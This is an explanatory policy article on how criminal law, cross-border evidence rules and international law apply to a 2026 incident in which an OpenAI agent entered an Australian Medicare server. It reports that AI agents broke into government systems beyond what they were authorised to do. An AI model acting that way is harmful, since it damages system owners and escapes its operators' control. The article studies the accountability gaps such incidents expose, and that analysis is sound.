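OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to, which is part of what a prosecutor would have to prove about the Medicare portal. But the most relevant Australian offence, unauthorised access to restricted data, also requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised.

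In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie said that because an agent is not a legal entity, a prosecutor has to prove the intent or knowledge of the person or company that deployed it. Hattie expects this to be very difficult when the agent did something its operator did not direct or foresee. Hattie did not say whether anyone had committed an offence.

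Intent may be easier to prove in later cases, because under the Criminal Code people also intend a result if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In June, OpenAI could say that it did not expect its agent to enter a Medicare server. That would be harder for a developer to say if it ran the same kind of task, with the same internet access, after several such break-ins. But the prosecution would still have to show that the developer knew a break-in would happen, not just that it might.

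The code also lets a court attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. Internal warnings, test settings and decisions to continue a run could therefore matter more than the agent's transcript. Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University, told Information Age that it was disingenuous to call the behaviour "misaligned", because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. Her argument is reasonable about what developers should expect, but a criminal court would need evidence of what this developer knew.

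The Budapest Convention (the main treaty on computer crime) and the newer UN cybercrime convention contain the same requirement. Both require states to criminalise unauthorised access when it is intentional. If nobody intended the access, police may lack the suspected crime they need to request evidence from abroad. Negligence claims and regulatory penalties don't require intent, but regulators and private claimants can't use most of the fast routes that police have for obtaining foreign evidence.

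### Getting logs from a foreign provider

Suppose Brazilian police suspect that someone is using agents to cancel guests' bookings and resell the rooms. The police have traced the agents to an account with a US model provider and want the account's prompts. The traditional way to get them is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to collect evidence on its behalf.

1. The police and prosecutors prepare a request, and Brazil's justice ministry sends it to the US Department of Justice.
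2. US officials check that it meets US legal standards. For the content of messages, this usually means showing probable cause to believe that the account contains evidence of a crime.
3. A US prosecutor asks a court for a warrant and serves it on the provider.
4. The provider gives the data to the US authorities, who send it to Brazil.

A US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that mutual legal assistance requests to the US took about 10 months on average, and the European Commission used the same figure in 2018. A prompt log kept for 30 days would be deleted about nine months before the answer arrived. Police can ask for the data to be preserved while they wait, but the two 90-day holds in OpenAI's policy last about six months, so the US court would have to issue its warrant within that time.

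Governments have created several faster ways to obtain evidence held abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US providers to give US investigators any data the providers control, wherever it is stored, so a US warrant can cover a prompt that a US company keeps in Frankfurt. The Act also allows agreements under which foreign police send orders directly to US providers. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022, and the one with Australia in January 2024. Both cover only serious crime, generally offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and foreign police may not use them to target US citizens, US companies or anyone in the United States.

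The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. A prosecutor or judge in one member state can send an order for data to a provider's representative in another, even if the data is outside the EU. The provider has 10 days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. Authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30. An order for content usually requires an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, although attacks on computer systems qualify separately.

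The regulation's coverage of AI companies is uncertain. It applies to communication services and to services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A chatbot that saves conversations may qualify, but a service that only runs a model for other companies may not. A US provider may also object that US law forbids it from giving message content to a foreign government, and a court then has to review the conflict.

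The Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in 2022, lets police ask a provider in another member country directly for a subscriber's name and contact details. If the provider doesn't supply them within 30 days, the police can ask its government to enforce an order for them. That government should try to serve the order within 45 days, then give the provider 20 days to produce subscriber details or 45 days to produce records of who contacted whom and when. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect and had two at the end of 2023. These procedures don't cover content, so police couldn't use them to learn what the agent had read.

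The UN cybercrime convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. It would extend cooperation to countries outside the Budapest Convention. It also covers electronic evidence for any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Critics fear that governments will use it to pursue dissidents.

| Route | Time | Can it provide prompts? | Comparison with a 30-day log |
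|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | About 10 months on average | Yes | Far too slow without preservation |
| CLOUD Act agreement | Each order sets a deadline | Yes, for serious crime | Can be fast enough |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | 10 days, or eight hours in an emergency | Yes, if the service qualifies | Fast enough if police learn of the harm within about 20 days |
| Second Protocol | 30 days from the provider; 65 to 90 days through its government | No | Too slow without preservation |
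| UN cybercrime convention | No general deadline | Yes, for serious crime | Depends on preservation |

These deadlines start when police send an order, which they can't do until they know about the harm and know which provider to ask. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email came after 83 days, so even an order with an eight-hour deadline would have been too late to obtain a log kept for 30 days. OpenAI still had the evidence because it kept transcripts of its own runs.

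The faster routes were designed for providers' customer data, but the best evidence in most of the 2026 cases was the developer's record of its own tests. The e-Evidence Regulation covers only data from services offered in the EU, so it probably wouldn't cover records from an internal training run.

The guest can't use any of these routes, because they are for criminal cases. If she sued in Brazil, she could ask a US federal court, under section 1782, to order the model provider to produce evidence for that case. The court could refuse, and she would need a lawyer in the United States. It would be cheaper to sue the Dublin company in Ireland and ask the court there to order it to hand over its own logs.

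### Australia's investigation of OpenAI

Prime Minister Albanese announced a taskforce in September to investigate the Medicare breach. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that Albanese said the inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, and that he expected "legal consequences".

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a separate rapid review of how the government had prepared and responded. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, required the reviewers to consider whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement were sufficient, and what AI companies should have to disclose during an incident. The review was therefore not mainly about whether OpenAI was guilty.

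Australia had jurisdiction to make the rule and judge the case, but its power to get evidence was much weaker. The CLOUD Act agreement would probably not have helped. Unauthorised access to restricted data carries a maximum sentence of two years, below the agreement's three-year threshold, and Australian police may not use the agreement to target a US company such as OpenAI. They would have needed mutual legal assistance. At the average speed, a request sent on the day the terms of reference appeared would have been answered in late July 2027.

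Australia seems to have relied largely on cooperation. In its first email, OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, according to Information Age. The company later told Kobie that it was giving the affected organisations technical information for their investigations. Its chief strategy officer answered questions from a parliamentary committee, and White reports that Anthropic also appeared before the committee. Cooperation was faster than a formal request, but it left OpenAI with considerable control over which records Australia saw.

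On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It kept the full report secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether this was because OpenAI had not technically broken the law, so the public doesn't know whether the obstacle was intent, evidence or something else.

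Several recommendations address weaknesses in the case. One is for the government to consider making it compulsory to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Another is to protect companies that promptly report incidents and near misses, as Australia already does by limiting how agencies can use some cyber security reports. This protection could encourage disclosure, but the government would have to ensure that a company couldn't escape all consequences by reporting first.

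A third recommendation is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anybody intended the intrusion. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, with a defence for companies that had adequate procedures. In an AI case, the parties would probably dispute what counted as reasonable steps instead, and the evidence for that would again be in the developer's files.

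The government also plans an AI safety regulator and legislation in 2027. It is considering whether to make AI companies notify it rapidly of incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. These duties could be easier to enforce than a criminal order abroad, because a regulator can fine a company that wants to keep selling in Australia. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubts that fines will be enough for companies this wealthy and wants the people who run them to be criminally liable.

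### What states owe each other

A state might also complain to the state from which an agent acted. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, examined the rules for such complaints in *AI Agents & Global Governance* and in a related Just Security article, *Governing AI Agents Globally*.

According to its analysis, states must not use agents to violate another state's sovereignty or to interfere coercively in its affairs. They must respect human rights and protect people from violations by companies. They also arguably have a duty of due diligence, which means taking care to prevent agents developed or deployed on their territory from harming people, companies and governments elsewhere. International law does not directly bind companies. Under the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, they should prevent harm, but nobody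 can enforce these principles internationally.

The rule on sovereignty does not fit the Medicare case well. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* points out that nobody has suggested that the US government or OpenAI ordered the intrusion. A private company's action doesn't normally count as its state's action unless the state directed or controlled it.

Due diligence is more promising because it concerns what the United States failed to prevent. But Partnership on AI notes that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and an agent's actions may be hard to predict. The International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 that a state must not *knowingly* let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. No public evidence shows that US officials knew in June about the risk to Australian systems. A complaint about a similar break-in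 after September would be stronger because the danger was public by then.

Even with a good case, Australia would have few ways to pursue it. It could go to an international court if the United States accepted the court's jurisdiction, or respond with countermeasures such as sanctions. Neither is likely between close allies over a breach that Australian ministers called minor.

### Channels between governments

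Governments also need to be able to tell each other quickly that an intrusion was an accident. The Lowy Institute article argues that if a Russian or Chinese organisation had run the Medicare agent, Australia would have assumed the intrusion was a deliberate political act. Leaders in a military crisis might have minutes to investigate, rather than the weeks Australia had.

Countries already have several channels for contacting each other about cyber incidents. Members of the Budapest Convention have police contacts available around the clock, national cyber security teams exchange warnings, and since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of government contacts for serious cyber incidents. These channels were set up for cybercrime and cyber security generally. They don't require an AI developer to report an accident to its own government, so that government may have nothing to pass on.

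In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could let one government warn the other about an intrusion before the other discovers and misreads it. It would help if both sides agreed in advance what to send, such as the time of the intrusion, the network addresses, the agent's task and a contact who could stop the run.

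The receiving government would still have to decide whether to believe the message. A transcript could show that nobody told the agent to attack, but a hostile government could forge one, and the receiving government would have little reason to trust log witnesses in the sender's country. Records from the victim's servers would be more convincing, especially if they showed that the attack stopped when the sender said it had shut down the agent.

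The slow handling of OpenAI's email in Australia shows that friendly governments need such arrangements too. PM&C's terms of reference mention work towards common global standards for reporting safety incidents, which might at least settle whom a developer should contact.

### New treaties or existing law

Partnership on AI argues that governments shouldn't overlook existing international law. Rules on sovereignty, human rights and state responsibility apply to any technology, and took decades to negotiate. Governments can use them now, while a new agreement would have to be negotiated during a difficult period in international politics. Partnership on AI wants the UN to appoint a human rights expert to clarify how these rules apply to AI, and to use its new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI.

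Supporters of a new agreement can point to gaps that Partnership on AI itself identifies, including weak enforcement, unclear liability and conflicting national laws. More than 300 experts and 90 organisations have called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, citing agents as a particular concern. Clarifying existing law would not create a duty to notify foreign victims, nor would it give regulators and claimants the fast access to evidence that police have.

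Narrow treaties can take effect much faster than broad ones, though the usual objection to treaties is that they take too long. The UN voted to start work on its cybercrime convention in 2019 and adopted the text five years later, and states still had to ratify it. By contrast, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification in September, and it took effect in October. It requires a state to tell others promptly about an accident that could spread radiation across borders, without first deciding who was at fault.

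A similar agreement for AI agents could require a state to pass on a warning within 72 hours and preserve the developer's records for a year. It would leave blame to existing law, so governments might accept it more easily than a treaty on liability. But a nuclear accident is harder to hide than an agent's intrusion, and governments know where their reactors are. Each state would first have to require its own developers to look for such incidents and report them.
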